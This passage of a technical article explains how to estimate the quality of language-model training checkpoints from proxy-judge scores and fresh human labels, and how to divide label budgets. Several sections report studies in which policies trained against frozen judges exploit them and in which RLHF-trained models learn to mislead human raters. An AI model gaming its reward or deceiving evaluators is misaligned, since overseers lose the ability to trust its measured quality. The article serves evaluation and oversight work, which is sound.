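- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- Llama 3.3 70B with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

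A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, was the judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, stood in for human raters. The correction was a curve, fitted to the base policy's outputs, that converted each judge score into an expected GPT-5 score.

The clone, the reprompted model and the larger model all passed. The deliberately unhelpful policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31. Landesberg and Narayan define the residual as the label minus the corrected score, the reverse of the order used here, so the corrected score was too high for this policy by 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a failure, they advise recalibrating on fresh labels or not reporting an absolute level.

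In the three passes, the test failed to reject the null hypothesis at a strict significance level of 0.0125, which does not establish equivalence within a declared margin. The policies differed by prompt, seed and size. They were not successive checkpoints of one run, and none had been training against the judge. The oracle was a model that used the same grading instructions as the judge, so any weakness the two models share would not show up as a residual.

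A second experiment, on programming problems with unit tests as the oracle, shows that passing the transport test can mean little. GPT-4o-mini judged whether programs would work, and the correction to its scores came from GPT-4o's programs, 87.4% of which passed the unit tests. Two reprompted versions of GPT-4o passed the transport test, but their true rates were 87.2% and 87.4%, so a constant guess of 87.4% would have passed too. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs, the true rate fell to 80.9% and the mean residual was −0.065. That residual equals the whole drop from 87.4%, so the corrected score did not fall at all. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this failure to a model judging its own work, but a judge that can barely tell good code from bad would produce the same residual without any self-preference.

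### Residuals in actual training runs

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied the effect of training against the judge. Wang trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using rewards from frozen judges calibrated on samples from step 0, and measured true accuracy with the answer key. In one configuration, which paired the 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the judge's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91 over 150 steps while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. By the end, a rectifier estimated at step 0 would have been wrong by 0.42, and two dozen fresh labels would almost certainly have been enough to detect this error.

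Wang logged acceptance for eleven combinations of judge and policy, and the same subtraction gives shifts from 0.11 to 0.69 across all eleven. The smallest shifts came with the strongest judge. A transport test on right-or-wrong verdicts would need roughly 160 labels to detect a shift of 0.11.

Drift is not always this large. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured the gap between a calibrated reward and the true accuracy on 25,600 of the policy's own samples per run. The gap stayed flat throughout reinforcement learning, and the average reward never exceeded the accuracy, but an evaluator could not have known this without the answer key.

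A proxy can keep ranking fresh outputs equally well while its average error changes, so checking the ranking does not replace checking the mean residual. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a frozen critic applied to 1,024 new outputs at intervals during training. In the healthy runs, its ability to separate right from wrong answers stayed level, while the best cutoff between them varied from 0.33 to 0.64.

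### What a mean of zero can hide

Finding that a proxy's mean error is zero at one checkpoint doesn't show that it will be zero at the next, because errors of opposite sign can cancel for one mix of answers and not for another. Suppose the proxy overrates long answers by 0.10 and underrates short ones by 0.10, and the current checkpoint writes equal numbers of each. The mean error is zero. If further training raises the share of long answers to 70%, the mean error becomes 0.04, even though the proxy's error on each kind of answer hasn't changed.

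The share of successes a judge recognises can differ much between groups of outputs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges grading web agents, which are models that carry out tasks in a browser. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of the agents' action sequences, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third.

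The remedy is to group the fresh labels and check the mean residual in each group. *Causal Judge Evaluation* suggests ten bins by score. Labels can also be grouped by answer length, by prompt topic, or by whether the score is in the top of the range, where more and more outputs fall as training continues. Detecting a shift of 0.05 in any one of ten bins, with the significance level divided by ten, takes about 213 labels per bin, or 2,130 in all, compared with 125 for the overall mean. It is more realistic to use a few coarse groups, chosen beforehand for the errors that seem most likely.

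The choice of groups affects which calibration errors an audit detects. In simulations from *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), an audit based on extra features detected a hidden calibration error of 0.05 in 13% of trials with 100 labelled prompts, 44% with 500 and 98% with 2,000. When the error depended only on the confidence score, a simpler audit based on that score detected it more often, in 68% of trials with 500 prompts compared with 56% for the feature-based audit. With any grouping, passing the audit is evidence only about the averages that the evaluator tested.

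### Warnings that need no labels

Several quantities are free to monitor at every checkpoint:

- **Score distribution.** *Causal Judge Evaluation* flags a policy when more than 5% of its outputs score outside the range of the labelled ones, and also measures how far the old and new score distributions overlap. In the programming experiment, 31% of the deliberately buggy policy's outputs scored below the base policy's tenth percentile.
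- **Length and format.** A sudden change suggests that the policy has found a style the proxy likes.
- **KL divergence from the labelled checkpoint.** A large value means that the old labels describe a different mix of outputs.

These are good reasons to order fresh labels, but none of them can show that the old ones are still valid. Two groups of raters could agree on every output labelled so far but disagree about a style that has only just become common. The proxy's error would then depend on which group's labels it was compared with, even though the scores, lengths and KL would be the same for both. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows more generally that nobody can estimate accuracy on a new distribution from unlabelled data without assumptions about the kind of shift. The usual assumption is that the average label for a given input stays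 the same. This is reasonable if the input is the complete prompt and output and the raters are stable, but not if the input is a summary such as the score or the length.

Answer length and KL both failed as warnings in Wang's runs. Wrong answers that fooled one of the judges averaged 186 tokens (word fragments), while wrong answers that didn't averaged 183. In one planned comparison, the judges had begun accepting many more wrong answers at 5 to 7 nats of KL in one setting, but only at 14 to 16 nats in the other. A KL threshold tuned on the second setting would have missed the increase in the first.

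### Testing again and again

An evaluator who tests 20 checkpoints at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and no error has shifted. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25% here. At that level, detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 239 labels per checkpoint instead of 125.

With an ordinary difference test and a fixed number of labels, a Bonferroni correction makes it easier for a checkpoint to pass when the old labels no longer describe it, because rejection requires stronger evidence. If passing means the old labels can be reused, the correction guards against discarding valid labels, which is less harmful than reusing outdated ones. In an equivalence test, the correction guards against reusing outdated labels, because a stricter level makes it harder to pass.

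Estimates for a single checkpoint also become less reliable if evaluators recompute an ordinary interval after each new batch of labels and stop once the answer looks clear. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 agent runs, with a random share audited by hand, and recomputed the interval after every run. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of streams. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals built to be valid at all times at once, did so in 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

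The confidence sequence works like a series of bets. For each candidate value of the mean, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against that value as the labels come in. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. At any moment, the interval contains the values whose gamblers have not yet reached 20 units. This guarantee holds even if the proxy is inaccurate. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method, which stayed valid in simulations with biased judges, judges with strongly correlated errors, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases. Its validity comes from randomly choosing which cases people label.

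The guarantee of Ameur and colleagues requires a frozen agent and independently drawn tasks. An evaluator can therefore run a separate confidence sequence for each checkpoint, dividing the significance level among the checkpoints, but cannot continue a sequence through a training step. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an alternative by Podkopaev and Ramdas that allows the distribution to change by tracking the average loss over all data seen so far. A running average of the proxy error would lag behind the current checkpoint's error. If the error rose steadily from 0.02 to 0.12, the average would reach only 0.07.

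### Reusing old labels only after a pass

One rule is to pool old and fresh labels if the transport test passes and use only the fresh ones if it fails. Medical statisticians call this test-then-pool and use it to decide whether patients from earlier trials can supplement a new trial's control group. The review *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) lists its weaknesses. The test often misses a real difference when samples are small, so the analyst pools when pooling is wrong. An ordinary interval also doesn't account for the fact that the analysis was chosen using the same data.

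If the true shift is 0.05 and there are 400 old labels and 50 fresh ones, the test passes about 61% of the time. When it passes, old labels make up eight-ninths of the pooled rectifier, the quality estimate is 0.044 too high on average, and its 95% interval contains the true value about 1% of the time. When it fails, the estimate is 0.027 too low on average, because the test tends to fail when the error in the fresh sample is, by chance, larger than the true error. Over both outcomes, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 37% of the time.

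Replacing the difference test with an equivalence test limits the harm. *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (Yang, Liu and Evans, 2026) applies this idea to clinical trials and controls the false-positive rate of the final analysis. A simple version for a stale rectifier is to widen the interval by the equivalence margin on each side after the test succeeds. The chance of reporting a wrong interval is then at most 5%. If the true shift exceeds the margin, the test succeeds at most 5% of the time, and if it doesn't, the widened interval misses the truth at most 5% of the time.

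But in the running example, fresh labels are better used to build a new rectifier than to test the old one. Certifying the old rectifier to within 0.05 takes about 208 fresh labels and yields an interval of ±0.071. Discarding the old labels and building a new rectifier from the same 208 would yield ±0.028.

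## Labelling fresh outputs at each checkpoint

Estimating a new rectifier at each checkpoint requires no assumption about how the policy has changed since the last labels. The evaluator generates outputs from the checkpoint being judged, scores all of them, sends a random subset to raters, and computes the prediction-powered estimate from that pool alone. The labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same policy, so the average score cancels at checkpoint 2 as it did at checkpoint 0.

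Reweighting old outputs works only if the old policy often produced the kinds of output the new one favours, a condition called overlap. Fresh outputs do not require overlap, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends generating them whenever the model can still be run, as it always can during training.

### A hundred fresh labels or 400 stale ones

Suppose the evaluator scores 10,000 outputs of checkpoint 2 and raters label 100 of them. If the scores and errors have the same variances as before, the variance of the estimate is 0.16/10,000 + 0.04/100 = 0.000416 and the standard error is 0.020. (The labelled outputs are now part of the scored pool, but this only lowers the variance to 0.000412.) The true value is 0.68.

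| Labels used for checkpoint 2 | Centre and 95% interval | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 stale, with proxy scores | 0.78 ± 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 100 fresh, without the proxy | 0.68 ± 0.078 | 0.04 |
| 100 fresh, with proxy scores | 0.68 ± 0.040 | 0.02 |

The stale estimate has the narrowest interval but the largest error. Four fresh labels would give an estimate about as accurate as the 400 stale ones do, although four are too few for a trustworthy interval. Fresh labels have a smaller advantage if the proxy error has grown less. If it had grown by only the 0.0225 that the regression slope predicts, the 400 stale labels would give an estimate about as accurate as 66 fresh ones would.

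With independent samples at the two checkpoints, the estimated improvement is 0.08 ± 0.045, so the evaluator can conclude that the policy got better. Labelling outputs to the same prompts at both checkpoints usually narrows this interval, because a hard prompt lowers both ratings and much of its effect cancels in the difference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found that, on six machine translation datasets, comparing systems on different inputs instead of shared ones increased the variance of prediction-powered comparisons by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. The evaluator can therefore draw the prompts at random once and label every checkpoint's outputs to them.

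According to the same study, the normal approximation can be unreliable when labels are few. In simulations with heavy-tailed data, the ordinary test rejected true null hypotheses too often at small sample sizes. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the paired differences, was more reliable, but it assumes the differences are symmetrically distributed.

### Drawing the sample

All the outputs should come from one saved checkpoint rather than from training logs. A log covering many steps mixes the outputs of many policies, and those outputs are responses to training prompts, sampled at the training run's temperature.

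The prompts and settings should match what the estimate is meant to measure. To estimate quality for users, the evaluator needs a random sample of user prompts and the same system prompt, temperature and length limit that the deployed system will use. If that system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, the pool should contain answers selected the same way, because selection by score changes the mean error. If the pool has several outputs per prompt, the evaluator should compute the standard error with the prompt as the unit, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

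A random number generator should choose the outputs for labelling, and the evaluator should record each output's chance of selection. Raters can undo the random selection by skipping long or confusing answers, so the evaluator should follow up on missing labels rather than substitute easier outputs. The labels must stay out of training until the estimate is finished, for reasons given in a later section.

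Rating may take days, and the training run usually continues in the meantime. If someone saved checkpoint 2 or its outputs, the estimate for that checkpoint is valid however late its labels arrive, but it does not describe checkpoint 3. The evaluator can get a provisional estimate by combining the newest scores with the last completed rectifier. If the proxy error rises by 0.05 per checkpoint, as it does on average in the running example, a delay of one checkpoint makes the provisional estimate 0.05 too high. A decision that depends on the current policy's quality has to wait for that policy's labels, and pausing the run keeps the policy from changing further before they arrive. The evaluator should not report an estimate from the first labels to come back, since raters probably finish short and easy outputs first.

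### Labelling some outputs more often than others

Raters' time may seem wasted on ordinary outputs when the evaluator already suspects which ones the proxy overrates. Sending them mainly the suspicious ones biases the estimate, however. If output i has a chance pᵢ of being labelled, the plain average error among labelled outputs is, in large samples,

E[e] + Cov(p, e) / E[p]

so the rectifier is wrong whenever the chance of labelling is correlated with the error. Picking outputs that look overrated makes the covariance positive. The rectifier is then too large and the estimate of quality too low. Picking high-scoring outputs usually has the same effect, since errors tend to rise with scores.

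Suppose a fifth of checkpoint 2's outputs are padded answers, which the proxy overrates by 0.40 on average, and that it overrates the rest by 0.05. The overall mean error is 0.12, as before. If the evaluator labels 80 padded answers and 20 others, the unweighted rectifier is 0.33 and the estimate is 0.47. If the evaluator labels only padded answers, the estimate is 0.40. Either estimate would suggest that training had made the policy much worse than its original 0.60, when it had improved.

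The remedy is to divide each labelled error by the output's chance of being labelled:

mean of f over the N outputs − (1/N) × sum of eᵢ/pᵢ over the labelled outputs

An output with a 1 in 25 chance of being labelled therefore counts as 25 outputs when it is labelled. The estimate is unbiased because each output contributes eᵢ/pᵢ with probability pᵢ, which averages to eᵢ. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson form. The Hájek form divides by the sum of 1/pᵢ over the labelled outputs instead of by N. It is slightly biased in small samples but often has less variance. When all outputs have the same chance of being labelled, it is the ordinary rectifier.

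Datta and Polson (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting*, tested the correction in simulations where a background variable affected the probability of labelling. The plain average of the labels was too high by 0.053, the unweighted prediction-powered estimate by 0.008 and the weighted one by 0.001. The unweighted bias was small because the background variable had little to do with the proxy's errors. An evaluator who seeks out suspicious outputs cannot assume the bias will be this small. Datta and Polson estimated the labelling probabilities from the data, which works if the model used to estimate them is correct. An evaluator who sets the probabilities can record them instead.

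In the padded-answer example, the chance of being selected for labelling is 80/2,000 for padded answers and 20/8,000 for the others, so the weights are 25 and 400. The weighted estimate centres on 0.68, but its interval is ±0.058, wider than the ±0.040 from simple random sampling, because about 20 labels represent 8,000 outputs. If only padded answers are labelled, weighting cannot correct the estimate, because the other outputs have no chance of selection.

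Giving outputs unequal chances of being labelled can also narrow the interval. Zrnic and Candès (2024) show in *Active Statistical Inference* that the best chance for each output is proportional to the expected size of the proxy's error on that output. For the Hájek form, size means distance from the mean error. The best design here labels padded answers about twice as often as others, which narrows the interval only from ±0.040 to ±0.038.

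To apply the rule, the evaluator can train a model on old labels to predict the size of the error. Old labels are safe to use here because a poor prediction widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. However, an output with a large error and a tiny chance of selection would get a very large weight if it were drawn. To prevent this, Zrnic and Candès mix the targeted selection probabilities with uniform ones. With an equal mix, every output keeps at least half its uniform chance, so no weight is more than twice what it would be under uniform sampling.

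If the evaluator can tell which group each answer in the pool belongs to, using a separate rectifier for each group works much better in this example. Raters label 20 random padded answers and 80 random others, and the evaluator weights each group's mean error by its share of the pool. The difference between the groups then no longer adds sampling noise, and the interval shrinks to ±0.029.

### Intervals when the labels also fit a curve

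Evaluators often use the labels to fit a calibration curve, which converts each proxy score into an expected human label. Chen and colleagues explain that the most precise estimator uses the average label at each score. The original prediction-powered estimator uses the score itself instead, and the version tuned with λ uses a straight line. A line is enough for a judge that returns only pass or fail, but a curve can narrow the interval when scores are graded.

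With a fitted curve ĝ, the estimate is

mean of ĝ(f) over the N outputs + mean of (Y − ĝ₋ᵢ(f)) over the n labelled outputs

where ĝ₋ᵢ is a curve fitted without the part of the data that contains output i. Leaving that part out matters because a curve lies closer to the labels that shaped it than to new ones. The increasing step-shaped curves in *Causal Judge Evaluation* match the average of their own labels exactly, so without this precaution the second term would always be zero.

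A common mistake is to treat the fitted curve as known. In the running example, this would leave only the uncertainty from averaging over 10,000 outputs and give an interval of about ±0.008. The actual standard error with 100 labels is about 0.02, so that interval would contain the true value only about 30% of the time.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* measured this effect with pools of 250 to 2,500 outputs, of which 5% or 25% had labels. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the fitting step contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Coverage was lowest with a pool of 2,500 and 5% labelled. A larger pool reduces the sampling noise included in those intervals, but not the uncertainty in the fitted curve.

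A jackknife, which refits the curve with one part of the labels left out at a time, raised coverage to between 70% and 89%. It accounted for the noise in the curve but did not correct the bias from using the same labels to fit and evaluate it. A bootstrap combined with the residual correction achieved 93% to 99%:

1. Draw prompts from the pool at random with replacement, keeping all the data for a prompt together.
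2. Refit the curve to the labels in that draw.
3. Recompute the whole estimate, including the residual correction.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the interval from the spread of the estimates.

GPT-5 again supplied the labels in place of the raters. The coverage figures exclude the unhelpful policy that had failed the transport test. Fitting a curve to each checkpoint's own labels avoids relying on a curve fitted to another policy's labels.

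Another option is to fit the curve to old labels and keep all the fresh ones for the rectifier. The converted score is then a proxy fixed before the fresh labels arrived, so the ordinary variance formula applies. If the old curve no longer fits, the interval widens but remains valid.

### Why the proxy saves fewer labels as the policy improves

Fresh labels keep the estimate unbiased, but they do not keep the proxy useful. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study how far a judge can stretch a set of human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the proxy score and the human label, the tuned estimator is at most as precise as

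1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels without a proxy. For pass-or-fail labels and verdicts, they prove that no unbiased estimator using the same random samples can do better. A larger pool of scores does not raise this limit.

High agreement between judge and raters does not guarantee a high correlation. Consider a judge that always agrees with raters on 85% of outputs and makes as many false passes as false failures. Its usefulness still falls as the policy improves:

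| Policy's success rate | ρ² | Most the judge can multiply the labels by |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.47 | 1.90 |
| 75% | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 1.03 |

In the last row, the judge passes 92% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones, so its verdict is very weak evidence about any particular output. The judge has no average bias in any row, but the evaluator cannot know that without estimating the bias from labels.

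Dorner and colleagues' main theorem holds for any pattern of judge mistakes. If the judge agrees with raters at least half the time, but no more often than the policy succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can save at most half the human labels. The saving is often smaller. When agreement and success are both 90%, a judge that errs only by marking successes as failures multiplies the effective number of labels by at most 1.8. A judge that makes equally many mistakes in each direction multiplies it by at most 1.25.

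Their experiments with 2024 models agreed with the theory. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, with GPT-4 as judge, the factor approached two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

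The factor-of-two limit applies when judging an output is about as hard as producing it. Checking can be much easier, for example when a judge can run a program against tests. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the mistakes the policy makes, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. The theorem also assumes that every output is equally likely to be labelled. Stratified sampling can sometimes beat the limit, though Dorner and colleagues found that adding a judge to stratified sampling rarely gained more than a factor of two for leading models.

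A frozen proxy is likely to become less useful during training, because the policy improves while the proxy does not. Training against the proxy can also push nearly all outputs towards the top of its scale, where the scores no longer distinguish good outputs from bad. If ρ² fell to 0.5 in the running example, the interval from 100 fresh labels would widen from ±0.040 to ±0.056. The evaluator can use a different judge, since the estimator does not require f to be the training score. A stronger judge kept out of the training loop may save more labels.

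### When the policy misleads the raters

The estimators described so far recover the average human label, so if raters overrate the policy's outputs, the estimate will be too high. Suppose the raters were accurate at checkpoint 0 but overrate checkpoint 2 by 0.05. The estimate still centres on 0.68, although true quality is 0.63, and more labels from the same raters would not correct this. The transport test cannot detect the error either, because it relies on the same raters.

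Training can cause this kind of error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares models trained on an imperfect reward with models trained on an oracle reward based on correctness. In a human evaluation on 160 questions, training on the oracle reward made answers more correct, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Under the imperfect reward, approval and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers both rose much more. The paper concludes that models trained on the imperfect reward learned to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when wrong.

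Under the oracle reward, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated on programming. On question answering, the reward covered only the final answer, so the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure" because correct work was hard to recognise. Approval can therefore understate an improvement under one reward and overstate it under another, which makes the direction of the raters' error harder to predict than the direction of the proxy's error.

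The evaluator can check for such errors only with better labels, for instance from known answers or from experts with more time. If the evaluator obtains these for a random sample of outputs, the ordinary raters' labels can serve as the proxy scores and the better labels can supply the rectifier. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to crowdworkers as well as to models, so if the ordinary raters are less accurate than the policy, their labels can replace at most half of the better ones.

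## Dividing a fixed label budget among checkpoints

Collecting 100 fresh labels at each of 24 checkpoints takes 2,400 labels. The best way to divide that total depends on what the estimates are for. An evaluator who wants a learning curve needs a good estimate at every checkpoint. One who only wants to release the best checkpoint can give few or no labels to the poor ones. One who wants an alarm when quality falls needs only a small number of labels at each checkpoint.

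### Estimating the level at every checkpoint

Suppose checkpoint t gets nₜ labels and its proxy errors have standard deviation σₜ. With plenty of proxy scores, the variance of its estimate is about σₜ²/nₜ. One more label lowers this by about σₜ²/nₜ², so the sum of the variances is smallest when σₜ/nₜ is the same at every checkpoint. Each checkpoint's number of labels should therefore be proportional to its σₜ. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

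Take a run with five checkpoints, 1,400 labels and errors that become more variable as training goes on:

| Standard deviation of the error | Equal shares | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 280 labels, ±0.023 | 200 labels, ±0.028 |
| 0.22 | 280 labels, ±0.026 | 220 labels, ±0.029 |
| 0.26 | 280 labels, ±0.030 | 260 labels, ±0.032 |
| 0.32 | 280 labels, ±0.037 | 320 labels, ±0.035 |
| 0.40 | 280 labels, ±0.047 | 400 labels, ±0.039 |

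Although the largest standard deviation is twice the smallest, proportional shares lower the total variance by only about 6% compared with equal shares. If the evaluator wrongly expected the errors to become less variable and assigned the same five shares in reverse order, the total variance would be 19% higher than with equal shares.

The standard deviations are unknown at the start. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a two-step solution to the similar problem of dividing model queries among test questions. The evaluator first takes a small sample from every group to estimate the standard deviations, then divides the remaining budget in proportion to them. This works for checkpoints if all of them are saved and the labelling can wait until the run is over. During the run, nobody can sample a checkpoint that does not exist yet, so equal shares are a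 sensible default.

### Finding the best checkpoint

Labels used on clearly worse checkpoints don't help identify the best one. Suppose the two leading checkpoints in the table are the ones with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.32, and they differ by 0.04 in true quality. With 260 and 320 labels respectively, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.024, so the better checkpoint gets the higher estimate about 95% of the time. If all 1,400 labels went to these two, the standard error would fall to 0.0155 and the better checkpoint would get the higher estimate more than 99% of the time.

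The evaluator has to find out which checkpoints lead, so the allocation has to adapt as labels arrive. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) study this problem for rankings of finished models in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. Their method chooses which two models people compare next, adds a judge's verdicts, and weights each human vote by the inverse of the probability that its pair was chosen. Without the weights, frequently compared pairs can distort the ranking no matter how many votes come in. They also prove that an imperfect judge cannot replace all random sampling, so the evaluator must keep making some comparisons that look uninformative. In synthetic tests, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision. It assumes a fixed distribution of prompts and a fixed set of models, both of which hold for saved checkpoints.

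When quality rises and then falls during training, the checkpoints around the peak are nearly equal in quality. Telling apart two that differ by 0.005 would take more than 100,000 labels at the standard deviations above, and choosing the worse one would lower quality by only 0.005, so the evaluator can treat them as tied. But the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If five checkpoints are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, the highest estimate exceeds the true quality by 0.023 on average. To report an unbiased estimate for the chosen checkpoint, the evaluator can use a separate set of labels collected after the choice.

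Sometimes developers only need to know whether the latest checkpoint improves on the previous one. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) proposes a procedure that classifies an update as better, worse or within a tolerance of the previous version. It labels one prompt at a time and stops when the evidence is conclusive, with a limit on the chance of a wrong decision whenever it stops. Easy decisions therefore leave more labels for later checkpoints. Each prompt scores 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. A prompt needs no label if both versions give the same final answer, because its score must be 0.

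Their analysis shows that Neyman allocation, which is best for estimating a level, can be poor for making a decision. Suppose a judge is 99% sure that only the new version answers a prompt correctly. Neyman allocation rarely labels such a prompt, so it gives the label a very large weight when it does. Like the confidence sequences described earlier, the procedure accumulates evidence by betting, and its bets must be small enough to survive every possible outcome. A label of −1 is possible here, and its weight would make the loss enormous. The bets must therefore stay small, and evidence builds slowly even if no such label ever appears. In simulations, improving the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels that Neyman allocation required.

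Zhou and colleagues instead label each prompt at a rate at least proportional to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. This method needed fewer labels than every other method they tried, in simulations and on two sets of real model updates. The guarantee covers two fixed versions of the model and a fixed pool of prompts, so each new pair of checkpoints needs a new test.

### Raising an alarm when quality falls

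An alarm needs only enough labels at each checkpoint to detect a serious drop in quality. Suppose the evaluator wants to know when quality is 0.10 below a fixed floor, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the chance of any false alarm over 24 checkpoints should stay below 5%. A one-sided test then needs about 55 labels per checkpoint to detect the drop 80% of the time. If the drop persists, the chance of detecting it within two checkpoints is 96%. The whole run uses 1,320 of the 2,400 labels, leaving 1,080 for other uses.

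*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) develops sequential tests for the same purpose. The tests combine a few true labels with many proxy labels and control the false alarm rate. According to the paper, monitors that use no true labels can control this rate only under the assumption that the deployed model is well calibrated.

### How often to label

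How often to label usually matters more than adjusting each checkpoint's share of the budget. If the evaluator labels only every k-th checkpoint and reuses the last rectifier in between, each labelled checkpoint gets more labels, but the reused rectifiers become outdated as the model changes.

With T checkpoints and a budget of B labels, each labelled checkpoint gets Bk/T of them, so the rectifier has variance σ²T/(Bk). If the mean proxy error grows by g per checkpoint, an estimate made j checkpoints after labelling has a bias of jg. Averaging the squared bias over j = 0 to k − 1 gives

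mean squared error = σ²T/(Bk) + g²(k − 1)(2k − 1)/6

The table gives the square root of this for T = 24, B = 2,400 and σ = 0.2.

| Label every | Labels each time | g = 0.005 | g = 0.02 | g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| checkpoint | 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2nd checkpoint | 200 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| 3rd checkpoint | 300 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.066 |
| 4th checkpoint | 400 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.094 |

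When drift is slow, labeling every third checkpoint works best. At g = 0.02, labeling every checkpoint and labeling every second checkpoint work equally well. In the original running example, the error grew by 0.05 per checkpoint. At that rate, skipping even one checkpoint nearly doubles the typical error.

The evaluator should label every checkpoint if the error's drift per checkpoint, g, exceeds σ√(T/B), the standard error of a rectifier when all checkpoints get an equal share of the labels. For longer intervals, the best interval k between labeled checkpoints grows roughly as the cube root of σ²T/(Bg²), so cutting the drift to an eighth makes the best interval about four times as long.

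When the two schedules have equal mean squared error, labelling every checkpoint is the better choice, because skipping checkpoints introduces bias, and an ordinary confidence interval accounts only for noise. At g = 0.02 and k = 2, the estimates at the skipped checkpoints have a bias of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.014, so their nominal 95% intervals contain the true value only about 71% of the time.

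The drift has to be estimated from the run itself. The difference between two rectifiers based on 100 labels each has a standard error of 0.028, so one pair gives little information about a drift of 0.02. A straight line fitted to six successive rectifiers estimates g, the drift per checkpoint, with a standard error of about 0.005. In Wang's experiments with frozen judges, the gap between acceptance and accuracy grew by 0.42 over 150 steps in one configuration, which is an average drift of 0.028 per checkpoint if there is a checkpoint every ten steps. If the errors of those right-or-wrong verdicts had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the budget allowed 100 labels per checkpoint, the formula would favour labelling every second checkpoint, because noisier labels make it worth pooling more of them at a time.

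### Spacing labels by how far the policy has moved

Labelling at fixed checkpoint intervals gives a stretch of fast learning no more labels than a stretch of no learning. An alternative is to space the labelling rounds by KL divergence from the starting policy. In the best-of-n experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the gap between proxy and gold scores at first grew roughly in proportion to the square root of this KL. If a run follows that pattern, labelling at 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats keeps the growth in error between rounds about equal, whereas with labelling at 4, 8, 12 and 16 nats, half of the growth happens before the first round. Later in their runs, a term proportional to the KL itself became dominant, so later rounds need to be closer together.

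No practical KL threshold guarantees a small bias. If scores range from 0 to 1, the proxy error lies between −1 and 1, and Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its mean to √(2 × KL), with the KL measured from the last labelled checkpoint. Using this bound to guarantee a change below 0.02 would require a KL below 0.0002 nats, so the policy could hardly change. Wang's judges began to fail at very different KL values in different settings, so a KL spacing between labelled checkpoints that works for one run may not work for another.

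An evaluator can also use the proxy's mean score to decide when to collect new labels. In the running example, the error rose by 0.10 while the mean score rose by 0.18. At that ratio, an evaluator who tolerates a bias of 0.02 would collect new labels whenever the mean score had risen by about 0.036. The ratio tends to increase as the proxy stops tracking quality, so the evaluator has to update it after each round of labels.

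### Keeping labels in reserve

Any fixed schedule can fall behind if the drift speeds up. Suppose the drift is 0.005 per checkpoint for the first half of the run and then jumps to 0.05, perhaps because the policy has found a loophole. Labelling every third checkpoint is the best schedule for the first half, but in the second half it gives a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.020 for labelling every checkpoint. If slow raters return labels one checkpoint late, every live estimate also has a bias of at least g.

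Keeping some labels in reserve lets the evaluator label more answers when a checkpoint looks suspicious. In the alarm example, the 1,080 spare labels would cover 200 extra labels at each of five such checkpoints. The trigger can be one of the label-free warnings described earlier, such as a jump in answer length or KL. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a more formal trigger based on disagreement between models on unlabelled data. It is designed to detect changes that harm performance and ignore harmless ones, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of change. The absence of a warning is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and some scheduled labelling should continue.

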